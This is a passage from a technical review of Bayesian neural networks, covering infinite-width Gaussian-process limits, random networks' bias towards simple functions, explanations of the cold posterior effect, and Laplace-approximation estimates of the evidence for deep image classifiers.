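The weights also adjust for repeated examples. If a third example repeats the measurement at x = 1, each copy gets a weight of about 0.50 in the prediction at x = 2, instead of 1.00 for a single copy. Because the prediction is a weighted sum of the targets, the effect of an error in one target is easy to calculate. With the original two examples, raising the target at x = 1 by 0.1 raises the prediction at x = 2 by 0.1. Language models have no such formula, so researchers estimate the influence of training examples by other methods, such as sampling network weights.

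However, the formulas for the weights and the error bars do not include the targets, so both would stay the same if the target at x = 1 were 200. The prior alone determines which inputs count as similar, unless one uses the targets to adjust hyperparameters such as σ_b² and Σ. This is easy because the evidence has an exact formula for a Gaussian process. Williams noted that one cannot build uncertainty about such hyperparameters into the limit itself. If all the output weights share an unknown variance, the hidden units' contributions are no longer independent, and the central limit theorem does not apply.

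### MacKay's question about the baby and the bathwater

Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, described a drawback of the Gaussian limit. Every hidden unit's contribution becomes negligible as H grows, so no unit represents a hidden feature that captures something important about the data. In a 1997 tutorial, MacKay asked whether replacing neural networks with Gaussian processes had discarded something valuable. People had hoped that networks would discover features, but a Gaussian process only smooths data. MacKay thought that sensible smoothing was enough for many practical problems. He also suspected that an infinite number of hidden units might have been the wrong limit to take.

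A network with several outputs computes them all from the same hidden units, so fitting one output can help with another. In *Beyond Gaussian Processes*, Der and Lee recall an early reservation about Gaussian processes, that this dependence between outputs vanishes in the infinite-width limit. For MacKay's robot arm, an infinitely wide network with fixed hyperparameters would learn the hand's two coordinates as if they were unrelated problems, even though both depend on the same angles.

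A short calculation shows why the features disappear and when a finite network keeps them. Set b to zero, fix the weights into the hidden units, and average over the output weights only. The targets are then jointly Gaussian with covariance matrix σ²I + (ω²/H) Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ, where h_j lists the values of unit j at the n training inputs. To first order in 1/H, including unit j changes the log probability of the targets by

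(ω²/2H) [ (h_jᵀa)² − h_jᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹h_j ], with a = (K + σ²I)⁻¹t.

The term (h_jᵀa)² is large for a unit whose values follow the pattern of the targets. The posterior gives such units more probability, which is how a Bayesian network learns features. The other term is a penalty that does not depend on the targets. Its average over random units, multiplied by ω², equals γ, the effective number of parameters. If the targets look like typical draws from the prior, the first term has the same average. The data therefore change each unit's log probability by an amount of the order of γ/2H.

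With 50 effective parameters and 10,000 hidden units, γ/2H is 0.0025, and the posterior for each unit's incoming weights is almost the same as the prior. With 50 hidden units, γ/2H is 0.5, enough to multiply a unit's probability by about 1.6. The approximation doesn't cover a robot-arm network with 12 hidden units and 40 effective parameters, whose hidden units have to adapt to the task. So under Neal's scaling, a Bayesian network learns features when the data determine about as many directions as it has hidden units, or when the targets are very unlike draws from the prior. Shrinking the variance of the output weights to 1/H² and the noise variance to 1/H also lets wide networks learn features. The outputs of a network drawn from the prior are then close to zero, so the network can fit the targets only if many hidden units align with them.

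Theorists have extended this kind of expansion to deep networks. Yaida (2020), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, calculated how the distribution of a random network's values changes from layer to layer when the width is large but finite. The resulting prior over functions is slightly non-Gaussian. Yaida developed an approximate method of Bayesian inference for such priors. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) expands in powers of one over the width to obtain a sequence of increasingly complex theories, which one can compare by MacKay's method.

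More layers do not solve the problem on their own. In 2018, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues at Cambridge proved that, under broad conditions, a deep network also tends to a Gaussian process as all its layers become wide. Its covariance function can be calculated layer by layer. For erf units, the covariance from one layer replaces x̃ᵀΣx̃′ in Williams's formula for the next. Matthews and colleagues also compared the limit with finite Bayesian deep networks from earlier work and found that the predictions agreed very closely in some cases. Depth changes which inputs count as similar, but each prediction is still a weighted sum of the training targets, with weights that do not depend on the targets.

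Neal's own remedy was to use a prior on the output weights with tails so heavy that the variance is infinite, such as the Cauchy distribution. The central limit theorem requires finite variance, so it no longer applies. The largest of 10,000 Gaussian weights typically accounts for about 0.15% of their sum of squares. With Cauchy weights, the largest accounts on average for more than half, and this share does not shrink as the network grows. A few units therefore remain important at any width and could represent features.

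Neal had derived the distribution of such a network's output at one input, but had only empirical evidence for how the outputs at several inputs vary together. Der and Lee completed the proof. When the hidden units are step functions, Gaussian output weights give functions that resemble Brownian motion, whereas Cauchy weights give functions with sudden jumps, each from a hidden unit with a very large weight. Der and Lee also found that prediction becomes more difficult, because the distribution of an unknown value given the known ones can have several peaks, and its mean may then be a poor prediction. For networks with more than one hidden layer, Neal thought a combination of Gaussian and heavy-tailed priors looked most interesting.

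### Measuring the prior of a random network

The Gaussian limit leaves out feature learning, but it shows that a random network favours some functions over others. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues at Oxford used this bias to study why large networks generalise. A network with far more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which give useless predictions, yet training finds one of the good ones.

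The researchers studied functions that take seven bits as input and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions. The networks had ten layers of 40 tanh units. The researchers drew 100 million sets of random weights, recorded the string that each network computed, and counted how often each string appeared. Some strings appeared very often, whereas if all strings were equally probable, practically none would have appeared twice.

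The frequent strings were simple. Mingard and colleagues measured a string's complexity, K, with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which gives low values to strings made of repeated patterns. In networks with moderate random weights, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K). The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two trends cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity.

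A slightly weaker preference for simplicity would not be enough. If the probability of a function fell as 2^(−0.8K), a random network would be 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as likely to have a complexity of 100 as a complexity of 20. Each simple function would still be far more probable than each complex one, but there are far more complex functions.

To test whether this preference matters, the researchers changed it without changing the architecture, by increasing σ_w, which sets the spread of the random weights. In tanh networks, a large σ_w produces what physicists call chaos, in which each layer pushes similar inputs further apart. Williams's formula gives the extreme case for erf units. When the weights are very large and there are no bias terms, each layer turns a correlation c between two inputs into (2/π) arcsin(c). A correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.71 after one layer, 0.51 after two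 and 0.015 after ten, so the network assigns outputs to similar inputs almost independently.

At σ_w = 8, nearly all the random networks computed complex functions, even though Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. They had to estimate this ratio because it implies probabilities of around 10⁻¹⁴, far too small to measure with 100 million samples.

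### From the prior to trained networks

The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing. For simple target functions, networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than networks with σ_w = 8. The σ_w = 1 networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks learned more complex ones. The advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

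In another experiment, the group discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. The random learner's error grew steadily as this limit rose, but the error of the σ_w = 1 networks hardly changed once the limit was high enough to include the target. These networks could represent complex functions but seldom learned them, so excluding those functions made little difference. This supports Neal's view that a network with a good prior doesn't need a limit on its size.

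Bayes' rule is simple in this setting because the labels have no noise. The likelihood is one if a function fits all the training examples and zero if it does not. The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to the functions that fit, rescaled to add up to one. The evidence P(S) for a training set S is the probability that a random network fits it. Mingard and colleagues cite a bound that connects this probability to the error ε on new inputs, roughly

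P(S) ≲ exp(−mε),

where m is the number of training examples. If one random network in a million fits 64 examples, the error should be no more than about ln(10⁶)/64, or 22%. If all functions are equally probable, P(S) is 2⁻⁶⁴ and the bound is 69%, which is worse than guessing. For noise-free classification, the bound supplies part of the theory that MacKay lacked for the link between evidence and generalisation.

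To predict what trained networks would learn, the group averaged Bayes' rule over training sets. A function that gives the wrong label on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, this is 61% for a function with one wrong label out of 128 and 1.6% for a function with eight. (These figures overstate the true chances. The examples are half of all the inputs and do not repeat, so the exact values are 50% and 0.3%.)

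The researchers grouped the functions by complexity, K, because there were too many to include individually. For each K, they averaged the probability of fitting the training set over the five functions closest to the target, then multiplied that average by the measured prior for K. They used the results to predict how complex the learned functions would be, and compared this prediction with networks trained by a form of stochastic gradient descent from 1,000 starting points and training sets.

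The prediction captured the main trends for three targets, several sizes of training set and both values of σ_w. It hardly changed when the researchers used one function or 50 at each complexity instead of five. However, it concerns the complexity of the learned functions, not directly their errors. The prior explains the errors more loosely. Networks whose prior puts too much probability on complex functions are more likely to learn one that fits the training examples but fails elsewhere.

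The evidence for larger problems is less direct. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 5,000 small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Errors on new images again rose with σ_w, as did the complexity of random networks on the digits. Corrupting some of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the simpler prior. These trends resemble those for seven-bit functions, but the group could not calculate the likelihood for systems this large, so nobody has tested the full Bayesian prediction on them.

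### Simple by which measure?

The theory behind the 2^(−K) pattern concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string. No algorithm can compute this, so the researchers substituted a compression measure. Its value depends on the order of the 128 inputs, so shuffling them would change a function's measured complexity but not how often random networks compute it. Mingard and colleagues report that other measures give similar results, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of the method. For images, however, they measured how densely the boundaries between classes are packed, which is closer to smoothness than to program length.

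The theory also supplies only an upper limit. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* gives it as

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b),

where a and b are constants for the system in question. Complex outputs must therefore be rare, but a simple output need not be common. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the input bits are 1, is a simple rule by almost any account. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* describes a count of the functions computed by a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, for all 2²⁴ settings of its seven weights and one constant. None of these settings can compute parity, because no perceptron can. What counts as simple for a network depends on its architecture as well as on the length of the rule.

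The built-in Occam's razor that Mingard and colleagues describe in neural networks differs from MacKay's. MacKay's razor applies when one compares models by their evidence and, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* points out, does not require a higher prior probability for the simpler model. The razor that Mingard and colleagues describe operates within a single model, whose prior gives simple functions higher probability. This preference comes from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights, not from a deliberate choice, and it helps only when the function to be learned is simple in the same sense.

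### Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling

This account applies to trained networks only if gradient descent finds each function with roughly its posterior probability. A Bayesian could in principle draw random weights until some fit the data, but gradient descent starts from one random setting and adjusts it to reduce the error. Mingard and colleagues cite their own 2021 comparison, which found that the two procedures agree to a first approximation on many data sets and architectures. They also trained networks on the seven-bit problem with squared error, for which the infinitely wide network has an exact Gaussian-process posterior. The trained networks closely matched this posterior, although they were only 40 units wide.

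The experiments with σ_w are harder to interpret, because σ_w changes both the prior and the function gradient descent starts from. Gradient descent from large random weights may keep much of the complex function it began with, whereas the results of a Bayesian sampler that runs for long enough don't depend on its starting point. The Bayesian prediction uses only the prior and the likelihood, and it works at both values of σ_w, which counts in its favour. But the starting function is itself a draw from the prior, so a training procedure that changed it as little as possible might produce a similar pattern. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, offer a way to separate the two explanations, because their prior hardly changes with σ_w.

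Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all, not why one successful network does better than another. They expect feature learning to be an important reason why deep networks outperform other methods on large data sets. In an earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues thought their methods unlikely to explain how feature learning improves generalisation. In 2025 they wrote that the understanding of how gradient descent learns features was still in its early stages, even for infinitely wide networks. They also suggested that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser introduces during training, beyond the random network's bias towards simplicity.

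## Cold posteriors: when the Bayesian average predicts worse than a sharpened one

A Bayesian model average combines the predictions of many networks, weighting each by its posterior probability. In theory, no other method predicts better on average if the prior and the likelihood describe the problem correctly. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested the average on two standard deep networks. It predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way, but artificially sharpening the posterior improved its predictions. They called a sharpened posterior cold. Later work found several faults that can each produce the effect, so observing it isn't enough to identify the cause.

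### Sampling the weights

A Gaussian around one peak can miss most of a deep network's posterior. The alternative is to draw S settings of the weights from the posterior and average their predictions:

P(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ_s P(y | x, w_s)

The standard for accuracy is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method from physics that Neal applied to neural networks in 1992. Let M(w) = −log[P(D | w) P(w)], which for Gaussian noise is the M of ordinary training plus a constant. Imagine a puck sliding without friction over a landscape whose height at w is M(w). Its velocity m has one component for each weight. Each round has three steps:

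1. Draw every component of m from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one.
2. Follow the puck for many short time steps of length h. In each, subtract (h/2)∇M(w) from m, add hm to w, and subtract (h/2)∇M(w) from m again at the new w.
3. Compare the total energy M(w) + ½|m|² before and after. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(energy before − energy after)). Otherwise, record the old weights again.

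An exact simulation would conserve energy, so the sampler would accept every move. Finite time steps introduce small errors, and the last step corrects for them. If the energy has risen by 0.5, for example, the sampler accepts the move with probability 61%. After enough rounds, the recorded weights follow the posterior.

Every time step needs a gradient computed from the whole training set, which is too slow for most large networks. Noisy-gradient samplers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples. They also add friction, c, and random kicks:

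m ← (1 − hc)m − h∇M̃(w) + √(2hcT) r

w ← w + hm

Here ∇M̃ is the estimated gradient, r is a list of random numbers from a standard Gaussian, and T is a temperature, which equals 1 in ordinary Bayesian inference. At T = 0 the term containing r vanishes, leaving stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a common way to train networks. These samplers skip the accept-or-reject step, so they are accurate only when the time steps are very short. Noise from the batches also raises the effective temperature.

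### Turning down the temperature

At temperature T, the sampler aims for the tempered posterior

P_T(w | D) ∝ exp(−M(w)/T).

Suppose a model has only 1,001 possible settings of the weights. One is good, with M = 10, and the other thousand are mediocre, with M = 15. At T = 1, the good setting is e⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable as each mediocre one, but the mediocre settings together have 87% of the probability. At T = 0.5, the ratio is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 and their share falls to 4%, and at T = 0.1 it falls to almost nothing.

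Similarly, if the posterior over k continuous weights is Gaussian, a sample's M exceeds the minimum by kT/2 on average. With 1,000 weights, the excess is 500 at T = 1 and 5 at T = 0.01. A typical sample from the Bayesian posterior is therefore noticeably worse than w_MP by the training criterion, and the average predicts well only if the samples' errors largely cancel.

Dividing M by T does not move its minimum. It has the same effect as counting every training example 1/T times and multiplying the variance of a Gaussian prior by T. At T = 0.1, 50,000 images count as 500,000. At T = 0 only the most probable weights remain, so lowering T gradually turns Bayesian averaging into ordinary training.

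Some researchers temper only the likelihood. With a Gaussian prior, this is equivalent to tempering both the likelihood and the prior after multiplying the prior variance by 1/T.

### Two networks that predicted better when cold

For images, Wenzel and colleagues tested ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, which they trained on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes. For text, they used a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 20,000 training reviews. Both networks had a Gaussian prior with variance one on every weight.

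On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 92.2% of the test images correctly, and the Bayesian average at T = 1 did worse. The average's accuracy and the probability it assigned to the correct class both improved markedly below T = 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the average of 27 sampled networks was better than the ordinary network. On the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

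Wenzel and colleagues listed several earlier papers that had used temperatures below 1, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning had performed well at T = 1.

They first looked for a fault in their sampler. The velocities in a correct simulation have a known distribution, and theirs were consistent with it. The noisy-gradient sampler also agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on artificial data generated from the prior, using networks with ten hidden units per layer, and both predicted best at T = 1. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 1 remained best for every batch size from 32 to 256.

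This left the prior and the likelihood as possible causes. ResNet-20 networks with weights drawn at random from the prior each put nearly all the training images into the same few classes. Few people would expect a useful classifier to do this, so the prior was a plausible cause. But no choice of prior variance removed the effect, and the researchers did not claim to have found the cause.

### Long chains without altered images

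In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo itself on a version of ResNet-20, using 40,960 of the CIFAR-10 images and 512 of Google's specialised chips. Each sample took 70,248 time steps and roughly an hour. Three chains gave 720 samples and took computation equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 passes for ordinary training.

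At T = 1, the Bayesian average classified 89.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 83.4% for an ordinary network and 88.5% for an average of 50 ordinary networks. On the film reviews, accuracy was highest at T = 1 among the temperatures tested, which ranged from 0.03 to 10.

No test can prove that such a sampler has explored the whole posterior. The chains agreed closely on 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, but some individual weights clearly had different distributions in different chains. Since predictions depend on the function and not on particular weights, the agreement in predictions offers some reassurance.

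Wenzel and colleagues had used data augmentation on CIFAR-10, which means they trained on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. Izmailov and colleagues had not, so they tested whether this difference mattered by running the earlier study's code with and without augmentation. They also varied the normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

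| Augmentation | Normalisation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Batch | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Yes | Filter response | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| No | Batch | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| No | Filter response | 84.3 | 80.8 |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four points with augmentation and lowered it by two to three points without. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect was largely an artefact of augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test and thought the effect remained, although they called the result slightly inconclusive. Izmailov and colleagues read the same plot as showing that T = 1 was nearly optimal. Their own comparison is clearer, but it used the noisy-gradient sampler because they never ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with augmentation. The most accurate combination in their table is still a cold posterior with augmented images.

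Augmentation could plausibly have this effect because training averages the log likelihood over all copies of an image, so together they count as one example. Yet images of a cat facing both ways give a network more information than an image of it facing left. If the copies of each image carry as much information as five independent images, the image's likelihood should be raised to the fifth power, which is what tempering the likelihood at T = 0.2 does. But this cannot be the whole explanation. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024) cites work by Nabarro and colleagues in which the effect persisted even with a proper likelihood for augmented images.

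Augmentation also doesn't explain the result on film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues didn't use it there. Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' code with its default settings and obtained 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with the 81% originally reported. They also pointed out that noisy gradients and finite time steps tend to spread the samples too widely. Lowering T would partly correct for this, so sampling error is the most likely explanation for the film review result.

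### When the inputs change

Izmailov and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10 test images corrupted in 16 ways, each at five intensities. Many people expected Bayesian averaging to help here because it takes account of many plausible networks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Original images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6 | 70.9 |
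| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 71.0 |
| Average of 50 ordinary networks | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| Simple noisy-gradient sampler | 89.3 | 78.8 |

On corrupted images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which should come closest to the true posterior, lost its whole advantage over a single ordinary network. More elaborate noisy-gradient samplers matched its predictions on the original images more closely than the simple noisy-gradient sampler did, but they also did worse than the simple one on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that earlier reports of robust Bayesian networks may have reflected poor approximation of the posterior.

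They reproduced the problem with a small network trained on MNIST digits, by adding random noise to the test images. At one noise level, an ordinary network classified nearly 60% of the images correctly, and a single posterior sample only about 20%. The researchers argue that individual samples fit less well than an ordinary network, as the kT/2 calculation implies, and that averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. Lowering T to 0.001 closed the gap, but changing the scale of the prior did not.

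Weights that the data do not determine may add to the problem. A pixel in the corner of a digit image is zero in almost every training example, so its weights have no effect on the fit. Weight decay drives them to zero in ordinary training, but in a posterior sample they keep random values of the size the prior allows. These values do no harm on clean images, because the network multiplies them by zero. Noise in the corner makes the pixel nonzero, and the random weights pass that noise on to the hidden units. Cooling to T = 0.001 would make these weights about 32 times smaller. ARD would not help, because the evidence does not depend on the decay constant of an input that never varies.

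Izmailov and colleagues could still use the Bayesian average's confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from those in two other data sets, and it worked slightly better than the confidence of the 50-network average. The Bayesian average was much better at recognising that an image was unusual than at classifying it correctly.

### Priors taken from trained networks

Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, several of whom were at Cambridge, investigated the suspicion about the prior in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021). They trained networks without a prior and examined the resulting weights. In fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian. Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights across an image, and in those they trained, including ResNet-20, neighbouring weights in a grid tended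 to be similar.

The researchers built these patterns into priors and sampled the posteriors. In fully connected networks trained on images of digits and clothing, heavy-tailed priors improved predictions at T = 1, and cooling no longer helped or even made predictions worse. This is good evidence that the Gaussian prior caused the cold posterior effect in those networks. However, the choice of prior depended on the data, because the researchers based it on networks trained on images of the same kind.

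Fortuin and colleagues found that, in ResNet-20, a prior that made neighbouring weights similar improved the predictions but slightly increased the cold posterior effect, because it helped most at low temperatures. Heavy-tailed priors reduced the effect in convolutional networks but made the predictions worse. A prior can therefore make T = 1 the best temperature without being a better prior. They also found that the effect in ResNet-20 almost disappeared without data augmentation, in agreement with Izmailov and colleagues.

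### Labels that are too clean

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, argued that the cold posterior effect arises from using the wrong likelihood. People who build image datasets usually discard ambiguous images. Suppose three people label each image independently, and it is kept only if they agree. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 for each labeller, the probability that all three choose it is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. The standard likelihood uses 0.8, as if there had been one labeller. Using the cube instead is equivalent to tempering the likelihood at T = 1/3.

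If clean labels cause the effect, adding wrong labels should weaken it. Aitchison tried this, and Zhang reports that the effect did weaken. But *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) points out that curation explains only part of the effect. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 predicted better than T = 0.1 when augmentation was switched off. This is also hard to explain by curation, because switching off augmentation leaves the labels as clean as before.

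Cold posteriors also help on tasks without curated labels. *Priors Matter* (2025) describes Bayesian networks that learn to play simple video games by estimating the future reward from each action. Across five temperatures, with 50 runs at each, the networks scored higher at lower temperatures.

### Underfitting, and the method of approximation

Zhang argued that these cases all involve underfitting. When only the likelihood is tempered, the posterior average of log P(D | w) increases with 1/T at a rate equal to the variance of log P(D | w), which is never negative. Cooling therefore always improves the average fit to the training data. If it also improves predictions on new data, another distribution over the weights does better on both, which is what Zhang means by underfitting.

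He showed that the effect can occur without sampling error, using linear regression, where the posterior has an exact formula. Cooling improved predictions when the assumed noise variance was too large, and a temperature above 1 improved them when it was too small. Raising a Gaussian likelihood to the power 1/T multiplies its noise variance by T, so the right temperature restores the correct posterior. In MacKay's notation, cooling the likelihood means raising β, which MacKay re-estimated from the training data. A standard classifier has no equivalent of β, so a wrong noise level stays in the model unless someone adjusts T.

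Zhang's experiments with digit classifiers fit this account. A narrow prior, with a standard deviation of 0.0005, prevented the network from fitting the digits and produced a strong cold posterior effect. The effect was much weaker with a standard deviation of one. A larger network also made it much weaker, but Wenzel and colleagues had found that larger networks strengthened it. Zhang attributes this difference to the fact that Wenzel's group also tempered the prior, in which case cooling need not improve the fit to the data.

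"Underfitting" is a useful description, but it does not identify a cause. Because cooling always improves the fit, saying that a posterior underfits in Zhang's sense adds little to saying that cooling it helps.

Zhang also proved that tempering the likelihood gives an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different model. With two classes and T = 0.5, a predicted probability of 0.7 becomes 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84, so the new likelihood is more confident. The prior also changes, and favours networks that make confident predictions on the training inputs, whatever the labels. This defends cold posteriors against the objection that they aren't Bayesian, but the new prior is hard to justify as a belief someone would hold before seeing the data.

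In the newest study, the cold posterior effect depended heavily on the method used to approximate the posterior and little on the choice of prior. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven fast methods on three image datasets, without augmentation. They tried four families of prior, from Gaussian to the very heavy-tailed Cauchy, and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The effect was strong in mean-field methods, which approximate the posterior by an independent Gaussian for each weight. It varied with the Laplace approximation, and was weaker in methods that train several networks together and push them apart.

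Cheng and colleagues suggest an explanation based on their co-author Odgers's finding that mean-field methods can overestimate the uncertainty in predictions. Suppose, for example, that the output depends only on the sum of ten weights, and the data determine that sum with variance v. In the true posterior, the individual weights vary widely, but their errors cancel in the sum. The mean-field approximation cannot represent this cancellation. With a weak prior, it gives each weight a variance of about v, so their sum has a variance of about 10v. Cooling to T = 0.1 brings the variance of the sum back to about v, even though nothing is wrong with the prior or the likelihood.

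Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors helped when they used sampling, but their mean-field experiments also showed little sensitivity to the prior, so these results are consistent with theirs. Cheng and colleagues kept the scale of each prior fixed and tuned their methods for accuracy alone, so better priors may still matter. For image networks sampled with reasonable accuracy, augmentation is the best-supported main cause of the cold posterior effect, since two groups removed most of the effect by switching augmentation off. Approximation error is a better explanation for mean-field networks, where the effect appears without augmentation.

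### One temperature, several possible faults

If a network predicts best with its likelihood tempered at T = 0.2, any one of the faults in the table would be enough to explain this.

| Fault | Why T = 0.2 compensates | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed noise variance is five times too large | It divides the variance by five | Re-estimate the noise level |
| The altered copies of each image are worth five images, but count as one | It counts each image five times | Train without augmentation |
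| Five labellers had to agree on each label | It raises the probability of each label to the fifth power | Use the labellers' separate answers |
| A mean-field method treats five interchangeable weights as independent | It divides the inflated variance of their sum by five | Compare with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |

We cannot tell from the best temperature which of these faults is present. MacKay faced the same difficulty when the evidence failed to predict test error for his robot-arm networks, and he identified the bad prior through an argument about units. With cold posteriors, the informative experiments changed one assumption at a time. In principle, researchers could use the evidence to compare the assumptions directly, but it is hard to compute for deep networks.

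Faults can also cancel. If the assumed noise variance is five times too large and every example appears in the data set five times because of a copying error, the posterior over the weights is exactly right and T = 1 is the best temperature, although both assumptions are wrong.

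## Computing the evidence for deep networks

MacKay's way of computing the evidence is impractical even for networks much smaller than modern ones. Since 2021, researchers have had an approximation that works for modern image classifiers. They have used it to set weight decay, to rank architectures and to learn which changes to an image should not affect the network's output. MacKay left open in 1991 how the evidence relates to performance on new data, and the approximation has revived that question.

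### The cost of a determinant

Under the Laplace approximation, the log evidence of a model H is

log P(D | H) ≈ log P(D | w_MP, H) + log P(w_MP | H) − ½ log det(A/2π).

Ordinary training already computes the fit to the data and the penalty on the weights. The determinant of A, the matrix of curvatures, is harder to compute because A has a row and a column for each of the k weights. It takes on the order of k³ operations, or about 240,000 for a robot-arm network with 62 weights. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 23 million weights, so its matrix would have 5 × 10¹⁴ entries and fill about two petabytes. Its determinant would take around 10²² operations. In *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) could compute the full matrix on one A100 graphics processor only for networks with up to 46,000 weights.

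In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021), Immer, Bauer and colleagues replaced A with a simpler Gauss–Newton approximation, which is JᵀLJ plus the weight-decay constants. J lists how much each output changes with each weight on each training example, and L contains the curvature of the error with respect to the outputs. The approximation ignores the curvature of the network function itself.

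For larger networks, they also treated each layer separately and described its curvature by two small matrices. One comes from the values entering the layer, and the other from the gradients that training sends back to it. If these matrices have eigenvalues r_j and q_i, the curvatures of the layer's weights are approximately the products q_i r_j, so

log det A ≈ Σ_l Σ_i Σ_j log(q_i r_j + α_l),

where α_l is the weight-decay constant of layer l, and each layer has its own q_i and r_j. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights. Its full block of A would have 10¹² entries, and the determinant would take about 10¹⁸ operations. The two small matrices have two million entries between them, and finding their eigenvalues takes a few billion operations. This is called a Kronecker-factored approximation. It ignores correlations between the weights of different layers and,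 within a layer, is generally exact only for a single training example.

MacKay retrained his networks after each change to α, which would take too long for a large network. Immer and colleagues adjusted the constants during a single training run instead. In their image experiments, they repeated three steps:

1. Train the weights in the usual way for ten passes through the data.
2. Compute the curvature at the current weights.
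3. Take 100 small steps that raise the estimated evidence by changing the constants α_l, reusing the same curvature.

The formula requires the weights to be at a peak, which they are not during training, but the procedure worked anyway. It could adjust about 400 constants in one network. A run took about twice as long as ordinary training, and cross-validation could have tried only two settings in that time.

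### Setting weight decay and ranking architectures

The table shows the percentage of test images that Immer and colleagues' networks classified correctly. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing. The baselines use weight decay values from earlier work, which chose them by cross-validation for every network except the residual network, whose layers add their output to their input.

| Images | Network | Baseline | Constants set by the evidence |
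|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Convolutional | 99.40 | 99.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 88.09 | 89.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 77.41 | 80.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual | 83.73 | 86.11 |

On six of eight small regression problems, the method did as well as or better than Bayesian predictions with cross-validated settings. It did much worse on one of the other two, a data set about yachts, where the version with the full Gauss–Newton matrix had an average negative log likelihood of 5.89 on test data, compared with 1.01 for the best cross-validated method.

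The group repeated MacKay's comparison of evidence with test performance, using about 40 networks per data set. The networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, had between 1 and 110 layers. The rank correlation between evidence and test accuracy was 97% on both data sets. It was 69% on Fashion-MNIST, probably because the evidence was often higher for a much smaller network than for a slightly more accurate one.

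Most of these experiments used neither data augmentation nor batch normalisation. When the group did augment the data, they tempered the likelihood at T = 0.2 to account for the altered copies. They left out batch normalisation because it conflicts with a Gaussian prior.

### When the posterior has no peak

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network by dividing them by their standard deviation over a batch of examples. If we multiply all the weights into a normalised layer by ten, the values and their standard deviation both become ten times as large, so the normalised values stay the same.

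Antorán and colleagues, most of whom were at Cambridge, worked out what this does to the Laplace approximation. Let w″ be the weights into a normalised layer and w′ the rest, and multiply w″ by a positive number c. The quantity that training minimises becomes

M(c) = βE_D + ½α(‖w′‖² + c²‖w″‖²).

E_D does not depend on c, so M keeps falling as c shrinks towards zero. M has no minimum, because at c = 0 the layer would divide zero by zero. The most probable weights w_MP, around which MacKay expanded the posterior, therefore do not exist.

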